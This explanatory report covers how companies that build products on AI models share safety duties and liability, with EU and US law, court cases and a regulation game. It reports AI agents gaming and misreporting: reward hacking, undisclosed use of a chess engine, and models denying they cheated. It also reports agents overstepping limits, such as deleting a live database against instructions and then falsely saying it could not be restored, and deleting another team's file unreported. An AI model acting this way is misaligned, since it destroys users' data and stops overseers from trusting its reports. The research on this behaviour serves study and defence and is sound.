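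*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gives numbers for one kind of interaction, between agents that can see one another's work. Reward hacking means passing an automatic check without doing the job properly, for example by writing a program that contains the expected test answers. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents.

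Agents were told that any work passing the visible tests would count. At the start, when the shared record of earlier work was empty, they cheated in 33% of cases. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. After an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% still cheated. On a fresh problem with an empty record, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

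An integrator can use this result because the integrator decides what its agents share. Suppose the hiring agent's maker runs ten copies at once and lets each read the others' finished rankings to save time. If one copy discovers that recruiters never object to shortlists in alphabetical order, the others can start doing the same. The company could guard against this with little effort by deleting rejected work from the shared record, not just marking it as rejected. No supplier could do this for the company, and testing one copy alone would never reveal the need for it.

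### Whether a cheating rate can serve like a stopping time

A robot integrator starts from its suppliers' stopping times. The closest equivalent for an agent's model appeared in December 2026, when the security start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of its safety tests. One of the 17 benchmarks gives agents ordinary tasks and measures the share of runs in which each model cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios.

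Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that the testers run each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and never reported it.

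| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four models with downloadable parameters | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they don't end up in training data. It pays for the public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to developers.

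These figures are very useful for choosing a supplier. They give an integrator good reason to avoid Gemini 3.8 Flash for unattended work unless it has a special reason to prefer that model. Differences between models ranked next to each other mean less. The interval around Claude Opus 5.5's 4.1% runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the test can distinguish a 4% model from a 60% model but not from a 6% one. Each rate also applies to a specific version, not a whole brand, as the gap between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 shows.

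The figures for an agent are much harder to use in a calculation than those for a robot. A robot integrator knows that a heavier load lengthens the stopping time, but nobody knows in advance which changes to an agent's instructions will make it more hazardous.

*Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) reports a small replication of a chess experiment. The instructions described the game to GPT-6 Astra as a test of its ability, and a chess program was available on the same computer. The model used the program in 20 of 20 attempts and did not disclose this in its final answer. After Hoang added a short file defining "your own ability" as the model's own reasoning, the model used the program in 0 of 5 attempts.

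Five clean runs prove little by themselves. If the model still cheated at a rate p, the chance of seeing no cheating in five runs would be (1 − p)⁵. That chance stays above 5% for any p up to

1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.45

so the true rate with the new wording could be anywhere from zero to about 45%. Even so, the drop from 20 out of 20 is real, and it came from a definition that any integrator could write. Hoang's own point is that "your ability" had more than one reasonable reading. Some of what testers count as cheating may be a fault in the instructions, which are the integrator's job.

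A model's cheating rate does not show how well it handles other hazards either. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest in Gray Swan's tests of resistance to hidden instructions in documents. The hiring agent reads documents from strangers all day, so its maker might sensibly prefer a model from the middle of the table above to one near the top. A robot integrator would do best to treat the tracker like a maker's reputation for good brakes, which helps it decide which arm to buy but does not replace measuring the stopping time in the finished cell.

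### The case for leaving it to the integrator, and its limits

In the 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that whether an output is harmful depends mostly on its use. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot distinguish a marketing department from a fraudster. They concluded that the main defences belong outside the model, where people know the context. Much of the later evidence fits this view. The chemistry agents and Hoang's definition both show that the same model can behave safely or unsafely depending on what is built around it. In the hiring example, the model's developer doesn't know which qualifications matter for a warehouse job, so it couldn't judge whether the agent's ranking was fair even if it saw one.

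The argument is weaker for hazards that turn up in almost any use. A model that cheats in half its runs is a problem for agents in accounting, recruiting and chemistry alike, and each integrator would have to discover the cheating separately. The cheating also appears to come from the reinforcement learning that developers use to train models to reason, which integrators cannot undo. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, described the buyer's interest to TechCrunch, as quoted by Faisal: "You want to know there is reasonable alignment in there by default."

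Finding such hazards also takes skill. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that when Britain's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks in 2026, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. An integrator therefore learns very little by asking its agent whether it followed the rules. In August, Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* described another British evaluation, in which agents running on both companies' models took unauthorised actions online. A five-person company cannot employ a team to run such evaluations, and its contract may forbid it to attack the model it rents.

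Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that detecting cheating usually depends on people or AI judges, both of which can be unreliable. Efroni proposes planting shortcuts in the test tasks so that software can automatically detect when an agent takes one. A small company could do this. The hiring agent's maker could leave a false copy of last year's shortlist in a folder that the agent has no reason to open, then check whether the agent's rankings start to resemble it. The test would take an afternoon and would reveal a form of cheating that reading the rankings would probably miss, though not forms that the maker hadn't thought to test for.

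So the two views mostly apply to different hazards. The integrator is the right party to judge whether the agent suits its purpose, and it can limit the consequences of any misbehaviour. But it depends on the developer and specialist testers to first find the faults that come with the model. Those testers publish results for particular versions, so the integrator has to check whether its own version was tested.

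### What integrators do in practice

At the end of 2025, only four of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues documented had their own system cards, and all four came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which also make the models. None of the companies in the study that build on another firm's model had published one. Only 23% of the companies contacted replied to the researchers, so the count measures disclosure, not testing. Still, without these cards, the builders' customers have the model's safety results but nothing about the harness. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* quotes a criticism that many developers "tick the AI safety box" by concentrating on the underlying language model.

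The safeguards that the companies documented were patchy:

- Nine of the 30 agents had no documented safeguards against harmful actions.
- Of 13 agents for businesses, seven offered options for setting up safeguards but described no sandbox, meaning a closed environment that limits what the agent can reach.
- Twenty agents documented a way to pause or stop them. Four had none, although they run without supervision.
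- Twelve offered no monitoring of use, or only a notice when the customer reached a limit.

Platforms for building agents tend to leave the safeguards to the businesses that use them. HubSpot's Breeze requires approval for actions by default, but a customer can set up an agent that reacts to events in the background without approval. Businesses that do this become integrators, perhaps without knowing it, like the factories that assemble their own robot cells. There may be many of them, as Staufer and colleagues cite a 2025 McKinsey survey in which 62% of 1,993 companies were at least experimenting with agents.

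### When a supplier's part fails

Published accounts of failures are scarce, and most are complaints. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 reports from users of coding sites and forums, which an AI model sorted into categories. About 43% describe agents that did more than their users wanted, and 17% describe destructive actions. The collectors rated 121 cases, or 3.4%, as severe. They did not verify the reports, and people rarely post about an agent that behaved well, so the figures don't measure how often agents go wrong. The categories also cover only what the agent did, not whose component failed. Two cases from 2025 are better documented.

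In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, which builds the agent on models from Anthropic and others. Although he had told the agent to make no more changes, it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then wrongly told him that he could not restore the data.

The deletion came from a failure in a model that Replit had bought in. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised publicly and said that the deletion should never have been possible. The changes he announced were all to Replit's own product. The company began to separate the database that developers experiment on from the live one, and worked on a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. Lemkin's instruction had been a line of text for the model to interpret. Replit replaced it with limits on the agent's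 permissions, which would hold with any model.

The other case involved a connector between Salesforce, where many businesses keep customer records, and Drift, a website chat agent sold by the American company Salesloft. Attackers stole the digital keys that made these links work and used them in August 2025 to copy data from hundreds of companies. Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, reported in early September that the attackers had copied the text of its customer support cases between 12 and 17 August. Customers sometimes paste passwords and keys into such messages, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own access keys in the stolen text and replaced them. It accepted responsibility for having chosen the tool.

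Testing the connector beforehand would not have helped Cloudflare, because Drift worked as specified and the attackers used it as an authorised customer would. The harm depended on how much access the stolen key gave them. The hiring agent's maker can likewise choose how much access its email connector has. It could ask each employer for access to the whole mailbox, which is the quickest to set up, or to one folder that holds only the applications for the current vacancy and empties when the vacancy closes.

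## Who pays when an assembled product causes harm

Suppose the palletising cell's integrator uses a camera system instead of a light curtain. Its AI model recognises people and stops the arm when someone comes too close. The integrator bought the system from a software company with 20 employees and hands over the finished cell in March 2027. A year later, a cleaner crouches behind a full pallet to pick up a torn box. The model fails to recognise her as a person, and the arm breaks her shoulder and crushes her phone. She cannot work for five months.

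Workplace accident insurance usually pays first. In return, German and US law shields the employer from most lawsuits. The cleaner, or an insurer trying to recover what it paid, can still claim against the companies that built the cell. What she has to prove, and against whom, depends on where the packing hall is.

### Which companies are liable in the EU

In the EU, her claim would rest on national law that implements the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which replaces a 1985 law. The new directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and the old rules continue to apply to earlier products. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), lawyers at Reed Smith, explain that the text originally gave 9 December by mistake.

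Under the directive, a company has to pay for damage caused by a defect in its product, even if the company was not at fault. The directive also settles a dispute among lawyers by counting software as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet. It treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), a guide for small Austrian businesses, compares the software seller's new position to that of a kettle manufacturer.

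The cleaner can claim from the integrator, as manufacturer of the cell. She can also claim from the camera company if a defect in its system made the cell defective. The integrator is liable for a defective component it built in, even if it could not have discovered the fault. If a manufacturer is based outside the EU, she can claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. A distributor becomes liable if nobody in the EU can be identified as responsible and the distributor fails to name its own supplier within a month of being asked.

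When several companies are liable for the same damage, each is liable for all of it, which lawyers call joint and several liability. If an injured person's losses come to €80,000, she can collect the full amount from the integrator and leave the companies to settle their shares among themselves. This protects her if the company that supplied the camera goes bankrupt.

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider foreseeable use, including a lapse of concentration by someone working near a machine, and the effects of other products that people can be expected to use with it. If a product is meant to prevent harm, the court must also consider its failure to do so. These rules help the cleaner, because people do crouch behind pallets and the camera system was meant to detect them. A warning in the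 handbook would not free the integrator from liability, because a manufacturer cannot make a defective product safe just by listing its dangers.

### When the component contains somebody else's model

If the camera company built its detector on a rented foundation model, the model's developer could also be liable as a component manufacturer, but the cleaner would have to show that the model itself was defective. A general-purpose model that fails to detect a crouching person in a dim hall may still be as safe as the public can expect such a model to be.

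Article 15 of the directive prevents any contract from limiting what an injured person can claim, so the liability caps in model platforms' terms have no effect on the cleaner. But the developer's documentation still matters, because a court has to consider how the developer presented its product and which uses it could foresee. A developer that clearly excluded safety functions, and did not advertise them elsewhere, would have a good argument that the model was not defective. It could also use the directive's defence for component makers by proving that the defect came from the design of the finished product or from its manufacturer's instructions.

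The directive exempts open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If the hiring agent's framework fits that description and a defect in it injures somebody, the company that built it into a product is liable, not the volunteers who maintain it. The limits of this exemption are uncertain. Januschewsky doubts that a free tool on a company's own website would qualify, and the same doubt applies to a model that a large company gives away to attract paying customers.

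### How an injured person proves the case

The cleaner still has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. This is hard because she was lying on the floor at the time and has never seen the camera company's test results, but the directive makes it easier in several ways.

If a claimant presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the companies she is suing to disclose the evidence they hold. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. A company may have to organize its records so that the claimant can understand them. Lanphear and colleagues expect this to be new to many defendants.

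A court must presume that the cell was defective if any of these conditions is met:

- the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence that it has
- the cell breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of injury
- an obvious malfunction caused the injury in ordinary use, as when a glass bottle explodes

To meet the condition on safety requirements, she can point to failures in the integrator's earlier work. Machinery law requires the integrator to assess foreseeable misuse of the whole cell. If the risk assessment leaves out the possibility of a person crouching behind a pallet, she can argue that the integrator broke that requirement. The European Parliament and Council give the lack of a legally required log as an example of a breach that leads to the presumption.

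Once she has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused her injury if the injury is typical of such a defect. The court also presumes a defect, or its link to her injury, if she shows that it is likely and the case is so complex that proving it would be excessively difficult. The recitals mention machine learning as one source of such complexity. She does not have to explain how the model works or why that makes her case harder. Footage of her in full view of the camera while the arm kept moving might be enough.

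Companies can rebut each of these presumptions. The integrator might show, for example, that a supervisor had hung a jacket over the camera that evening. Even then, it would have to explain why the cell did not stop when its camera was blocked.

The disclosure rules have two gaps that matter for AI. First, they require the defendant to hand over evidence it holds, but leave evidence held by other companies to national law. An integrator that never received the developer's records of failed tests cannot disclose them, so the cleaner may need to sue the developer to see them. Second, records may be deleted before she sues. She has three years to sue from when she learns of the damage, the defect and the company responsible, but a self-learning safety system in a machine has to keep its data for only one year, and the AI Act's minimum for logs is six months. A company that deletes its records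 on schedule probably doesn't breach the disclosure rules.

### Updates after the sale

A manufacturer can still escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product left its hands, but this defence no longer covers defects caused by software, updates or connected services that remain within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control if it can supply updates itself or through another company, or if it authorises somebody else to supply them.

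Suppose operators complained about needless stops, so in January 2028 the camera company sent out an update that made the detector less sensitive, and it now misses crouching people more often. The camera company is liable for the update as if it had sold the system that way. The integrator is probably liable too if its maintenance contract lets the camera company update the system automatically. The integrator would have a better defence if the food company had arranged the updates on its own, because making a connection technically possible does not alone amount to consent.

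The same reasoning applies when a product learns in use. A manufacturer that designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes.

A manufacturer can also be liable for harm caused by a missing update, if the update was necessary to keep the product safe and supplying it was within the manufacturer's control. The directive does not itself require anyone to issue updates. The manufacturer isn't responsible if the food company fails to install an update it was offered. But if the weakness was already there when the integrator sold the cell, the integrator may still be liable, because neither another party's carelessness nor an attacker's use of the weakness reduces what the injured person can claim. Only the injured person's own fault can reduce the claim.

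Companies can still rely on the "development risk" defence, which applies if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, so a small company cannot argue that it had not read the research. Published experiments on how agents fail make the defence harder to use each year.

Liability normally ends ten years after the product goes on the market. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period, and anyone other than the original manufacturer who makes one becomes liable as a manufacturer. The food company would become liable this way if it rebuilt the cell, unless it proved that the damage came from a part it had not changed.

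### How the companies settle among themselves

If the integrator pays the cleaner €80,000, it can seek a contribution from the camera company. The directive leaves how they divide the amount to national law. If a court found the camera company 70% responsible, the integrator could recover €56,000 and would bear the remaining €24,000.

Contracts matter again at this stage because Article 15 protects only the injured person. If national law upholds a clause that limits the camera company's liability to the €15,000 it earned from the sale, the integrator bears €65,000. An integrator that accepts a low cap from its supplier in effect takes on the supplier's share of any loss above that cap.

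Under the directive, an integrator cannot recover anything from the maker of a defective software component if the maker was a micro or small enterprise when it put the component on the market and the integrator waived its claim in the contract. EU law generally counts a company as small if it has fewer than 50 staff and either turnover or total assets of no more than €10 million. The camera company, with 20 employees, could qualify. The directive assesses a company together with its partner and linked companies, so a small subsidiary of a large group might not qualify.

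The rule protects a small company only if it is the supplier and has negotiated a waiver. A five-person integrator that builds on a very large developer's model gets no protection, although small integrators relying on large suppliers are the more usual case in AI. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated by their law firm in August 2026) notes that the German and Slovak drafts left the rule out. The German government considered it unnecessary because companies can already agree on such waivers under general contract law.

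### How far the member states have got

The cleaner's rights depend on whether her country has written the directive into its own law, which every member state had to do by 9 December 2026. Hungary finished in December 2025, and Lithuania and Croatia followed in the summer of 2026, according to Lanphear and colleagues. Germany's parliament passed its bill on 8 October, in a vote that Hausding (2026) announced in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, calls the new law the first comprehensive reform of German product liability since 1989 and expects that the courts will have to work out when a software error justifies a claim.

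Other countries are late in implementing the directive. On 4 December, Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament, Januschewsky reports. In September, Lanphear and colleagues knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. An injured person generally cannot rely on an unimplemented directive against a private company. Courts in late countries must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, but this may not let them apply its new presumptions. Until these countries act, a cleaner harmed by the same camera system could have a much easier case in Munich than in Madrid.

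The national versions that exist also differ. Finland does not allow the development risk defence at all. The Finnish and Swedish proposals may make the presumption easier to obtain, because they require a claimant to show only difficulties rather than the directive's "excessive difficulties". Lanphear and colleagues, who write for defence lawyers, doubt that the directive permits this lower threshold and expect claimants to look for the most favourable court.

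### The component-parts rule in the United States

If the packing hall were in Ohio, the cleaner could sue the integrator for selling a defective machine. Whether she could also sue the suppliers would depend on state law, because the United States has no general federal product liability law. Many state courts consult the Restatements, treatises in which the American Law Institute summarises the law. Section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) covers component suppliers.

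A supplier is not liable merely because somebody built its component into a dangerous product. The Institute reasoned that suppliers would otherwise have to check the decisions of a business that is already responsible for the finished product. Sayidali, in *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability*, sets out the two exceptions. A supplier is liable if its component is defective and causes the harm, or if the supplier substantially takes part in the integration and the integration makes the finished product defective.

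A claimant first has to show that the component the supplier sold is a product. The Restatement defines a product as tangible property, but includes other things if people distribute and use them in a similar way. Whether software qualifies is still contested, although the judge in the Holbrook case treated a program as part of an assembly line.

To show that the camera system itself was defective, the cleaner would usually rely on its design. Under the Restatement, she would have to prove that a reasonable alternative design, such as a model trained on more pictures of crouching people, would have reduced the risk. That normally requires an expert witness. Some states instead apply a test based on what an ordinary user would expect, which is closer to the European test.

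If the camera system was sound, she could still win by showing that its maker substantially took part in the integration. The Institute's comments give examples, such as designing a component specifically for the finished product at the buyer's invitation, or playing a large part in choosing which component to use. Building a part to the buyer's specifications or giving technical advice about it is not enough on its own. So if the camera company's engineers only explained how to mount the cameras, that was probably not substantial participation. It may have been if they worked out the camera positions and decided how long the arm should stay still.

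A component maker that took part in the integration is liable only if the integration made the cell defective and that defect caused the injury. If the cameras were well placed and a faulty brake caused the arm to strike the cleaner, the camera company's role in placing them would not make it liable.

The two systems can produce different results for the same four companies:

| Company | EU directive | US component-parts rule |
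|---|---|---|
| Integrator | Liable if the cell is defective, including through a component it built in | Liable as seller of a defective cell |
| Camera company | Liable if its system is defective and made the cell defective | Liable if its system is defective, or if it substantially took part in an integration that made the cell defective |
| Maker of a sound arm | Not liable as a component maker | Liable only if it substantially took part in such an integration |
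| Food company | Liable only if it built or substantially modified the cell, and accident insurance law may still protect it | Usually protected by workers' compensation law |

The American rule can therefore reach a supplier whose component has no defect. The EU directive requires a defect in the component, unless the supplier did so much of the design that it counts as a manufacturer of the whole product. The American rule is the greater risk for a model developer that sends engineers to help a customer build an agent.

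### Garcia v. Character Technologies

A lawsuit over the death of a boy in Florida was the first prominent test of the component-parts rule on a language model. Sewell Setzer III began using Character.AI, an app for talking with AI-generated characters, soon after he turned 14 in April 2023. He grew attached to a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, his mental health declined severely. He died by suicide in February 2024. Garcia sued that October, alleging that the designers had given the characters human mannerisms, not checked users' ages and provided no proper way to exclude indecent content or report problems.

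Garcia sued both Character Technologies, which made the app, and Google. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who founded Character Technologies, had worked on the underlying technology as engineers at Google. According to the complaint, Google decided in 2021 not to release the technology after employees warned that people might read too much meaning into its words. Shazeer and De Freitas left to start Character Technologies, which ran its app on Google's cloud. Google later licensed the technology and rehired key engineers.

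Google asked the court to dismiss the claim that it had made a component of the app. As Edwards, Saxon and Harmon (2025), in *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?*, relate, it argued that Garcia had not alleged that the app contained any proprietary Google part, or that Google had substantially taken part in integrating one. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway rejected this argument. Eric Goldman's blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* lists the allegations on which she relied:

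- Engineers invented the model and first built it at Google.
- Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app.
- It gave Character Technologies access to its cloud infrastructure.
- It substantially took part in integrating its models into the app.
- That integration made the app defective and caused Setzer's death.

The judge also held that the app was a product for claims about its design, such as the missing age check, but not for claims based on the ideas or expressions in the conversations. She declined to treat the model's output as protected speech at that stage. She dismissed only one claim, for intentionally causing emotional distress.

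Google said it strongly disagreed with the ruling. A spokesperson told Law360 that Google and Character.AI were entirely separate and that Google "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component of it (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, 2025). Garcia's lawyer, Matt Bergman, called the ruling historic but acknowledged that the court "did not pick winners or losers".

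Bergman was right to be cautious, because a judge who decides a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether the law would then offer a remedy. Judge Conway therefore decided that a component-parts claim against a supplier of model technology was legally possible. She did not find that Google had taken part in the integration, that the app was defective or that it had caused the death. Google had not yet been able to present evidence about what it did after 2021. Other courts are free to disagree with a single trial judge.

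No court decided those questions. In January 2026, the parties told the court they had agreed to settle, and they did not publish the terms. A settlement is not an admission of liability, so the order remains the main part of the case that later plaintiffs can cite.

Commentators disagree about how much the order threatens other model developers. Eric Goldman's blog warned that, on the court's reasoning, any company that lets others build on its model might be liable for any resulting harm, which could drive developers to offer only their own products. Sayidali reads the order more narrowly, as a warning to suppliers that help to customise and integrate what they sell. The narrower reading fits section 5 better, because the allegation of substantial participation was essential to the claim. But two of the facts behind that allegation, cloud access and a contribution of AI technology, are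 true of almost every company that rents out a model. Judge Conway did not explain whether they would have been enough without the founders' history at Google.

A European court would probably find it easier to treat the app as a product, since the directive counts software as a product and covers death and medically recognised psychological harm. A defendant could still make a version of the American argument about content by claiming that a chatbot's words are "information", which the directive excludes from its definition of a product.

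### Blaming the software

A company that offers an AI product to the public may argue that the AI acted on its own. Air Canada made a similar argument in a small case in British Columbia. In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction afterwards. Air Canada's policy did not allow that, and the airline refused to pay.

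*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) recounts how a tribunal in February 2024 rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts, and it did not concern a supplier. But it shows how readily a tribunal will hold the deploying company responsible for what its software tells a customer, since the customer, Moffatt, did not have to find out who had built the chatbot.

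California has put a similar principle into statute. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This covers model developers, integrators and deployers.

AB 316 creates no new liability. A claimant must still prove negligence, a defective product or some other ground. Defendants can still use other defences, such as disputing what caused the harm, arguing that nobody could have foreseen it, or blaming another company. If the cleaner's accident happened in California, the integrator could not use the model's autonomy as a defence, but it could present evidence that the camera company had trained the model badly.

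### The rejected applicant

Neither legal system treats the hiring agent's victims as it treats the cleaner. If the agent ranks a qualified applicant low because she took three years off to care for a parent, and the employer rejects her, she has lost a job but has no injury or damaged property.

The EU directive gives her no claim for that. It covers death, personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction of data that people don't use for work. Under its recitals, pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination should not by themselves trigger liability. These limits also affect the cleaner. She can claim for her phone even though she also used it at work, but she can claim for photographs lost with it only if she had no backup and did not use them professionally. If a hidden instruction made the agent email a hundred CVs to a stranger, the applicants would have no claim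 under the directive either, because it covers the destruction of data but not leaks.

The directive also does not cover money that an agent loses. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable for harm to people, but customers can be left to bear financial losses. JPMorgan, for example, leaves losses caused by its AI agent with the client.

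The applicant therefore has to use other laws. European equality law requires an employer to disprove discrimination once a rejected applicant has shown facts that suggest it. Those facts are hard for her to find, since she sees only her own rejection. A career break is also not a protected characteristic in itself, so she would have to show that the ranking disadvantaged women, for instance. Data protection law allows compensation for unlawful processing, and it may apply to the integrator. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company which calculates a score can itself be making an automated decision if its customer relies heavily on that score. An integrator seems to be in a similar position if recruiters always follow its hiring agent's rankings.

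In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability that would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, including claims for breaches of fundamental rights. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. In October 2026, members of the European Parliament were arguing about whether to bring such rules back, according to Stanciuc's *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026).

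In the United States, product liability would not help the applicant much either, since the component-parts rule covers harm to persons or property. Federal discrimination law might help, and a current case involves a company in the integrator's position. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used screening software from Workday, and every one rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday but none of the employers.

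Workday argued that it was not an employer. In July 2024, the judge allowed Mobley's claim that Workday had acted as the employers' agent because they had allegedly delegated the job of rejecting candidates to its software. She distinguished the software, as alleged, from a tool that only applies an employer's criteria mechanically. She dismissed the claims that Workday was an employment agency and that it had discriminated intentionally. In May 2025, she let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 and over so that they could join the age claim. As in Garcia, the 2024 order decided only that the theory was legally possible, and Mobley still has to prove that the software disadvantaged people like him.

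If the theory holds, a rejected applicant could sue the hiring agent's maker directly, without first finding out which of the maker's customers had misused the agent. The theory would be much harder to apply to the developer of the underlying model, because an employer delegates its screening to the agent's maker and may not know whose model the agent uses.

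## How the split of duties changes what each company does about safety

A company that expects to pay for a harm has a reason to prevent it. The rules on who must assess a product beforehand and who pays for any harm therefore affect how much each company in the chain spends on safety.

Lawyers and economists often start from the principle that the duty should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi called that party the "cheapest cost avoider" and made the argument famous in his 1970 book *The Costs of Accidents*.

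For the hiring agent, which company can prevent a harm most cheaply depends on the hazard. Suppose a foundation model tends to mark down people who took career breaks, and 1,000 companies build products on it. If each company spends €20,000 on finding and correcting the fault, they spend €20 million in total, while the developer might do the same job once for €500,000. But the hiring agent's maker can find out with one phone call whether a warehouse job really requires a forklift licence. The developer would have to make that call for every job at every customer of every company that uses its model.

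This reasoning wrongly treats each company's effort as fixed. A developer that knows the law makes integrators test for bias may decide to test less itself. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Benjamin Laufer, a researcher at Cornell Tech, compares this to a hypothetical food safety law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but requires nothing of their large suppliers. The suppliers could relax their own checks, knowing that every restaurant will do a final inspection.

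### A game with two companies

The formal model behind the restaurant comparison comes from *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025), which treats AI development as a game in which each player chooses whatever earns it the most, given how it expects the other to respond. Yildirim (2026), in *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim*, reported that the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the paper in July 2026.

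A developer makes a general-purpose model, and a specialist, acting as the integrator, adapts it for a particular market. Before either company acts, a regulator announces the rules. It can set a minimum level of safety, or floor, for the model when it leaves the developer, for the finished product, or for both. The developer then decides how safe to make the model. The specialist sees the result and decides how much safety to add. The two share the revenue, but if either drops out, both earn nothing.

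In the simplest version, safety is a single number that starts at 0. The developer raises it to s₀ and the specialist raises it further to s₁. Revenue grows in step with s₁, because customers pay more for a safer product. Each company's cost grows with the square of what it adds, so adding twice as much safety costs four times as much. With revenue and costs scaled to 1, as in the paper's own worked example, the profits are

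Developer's profit = d × s₁ − s₀²

Specialist's profit = (1 − d) × s₁ − (s₁ − s₀)²

where d is the developer's share of the revenue.

Suppose the two share equally, so that d is 0.5, and there is no rule. Each extra unit of safety brings the specialist 0.5 in revenue, while its cost rises at twice the amount it has already added, so the specialist stops after adding 0.25. The same reasoning makes the developer stop at 0.25. The finished product reaches 0.5, and each company earns

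0.5 × 0.5 − 0.25² = 0.1875

Now the regulator requires the finished product to reach 0.4. The rule looks harmless, since the product is already at 0.5. But it gives the developer the option of doing nothing. The specialist would then have to bring the product from 0 to 0.4 by itself, and it would still do so, because it would earn

0.5 × 0.4 − 0.4² = 0.04

which is better than dropping out. The developer would earn 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 without spending anything, and that is more than the 0.1875 it earned before. So the developer stops investing, the safety of the product falls from 0.5 to 0.4, and both companies comply with the law.

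Laufer and colleagues call this effect backfiring, and in this example any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 causes it. With a lower floor, the developer would lose more revenue than it saved by doing nothing, so it carries on as before. A floor above 0.5 makes the product safer than it was.

The same formulas show what other rules would do:

| Rule | Safety of the model | Safety of the finished product | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
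|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Product must reach 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Model must reach 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Product must reach 1.0 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Model must reach 0.5 and product 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With floors on both companies, the product is twice as safe as without any rule, and both earn more. They don't agree to this between themselves because the specialist would break the agreement. Once the developer has brought the model to 0.5, the specialist earns 0.25 if it keeps its promise to reach 1.0, but 0.3125 if it adds only 0.25 and stops at 0.75. That would leave the developer with 0.125, which is less than it earns with no agreement. The developer can work this out in advance, so it never makes the larger investment.

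A law that binds both companies removes the problem, because the developer no longer has to trust the specialist. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may help explain why some companies publicly ask for regulation.

### What the result depends on

The effect holds beyond these numbers. For the simple game, the paper proves that some weak floor on the specialist backfires however the two companies divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share. It proves a similar result for a later version of the game in which the companies also invest in the product's performance. That result covers every game with this kind of cost in which both companies would have invested in safety and performance anyway, unless investing in one makes the other too expensive.

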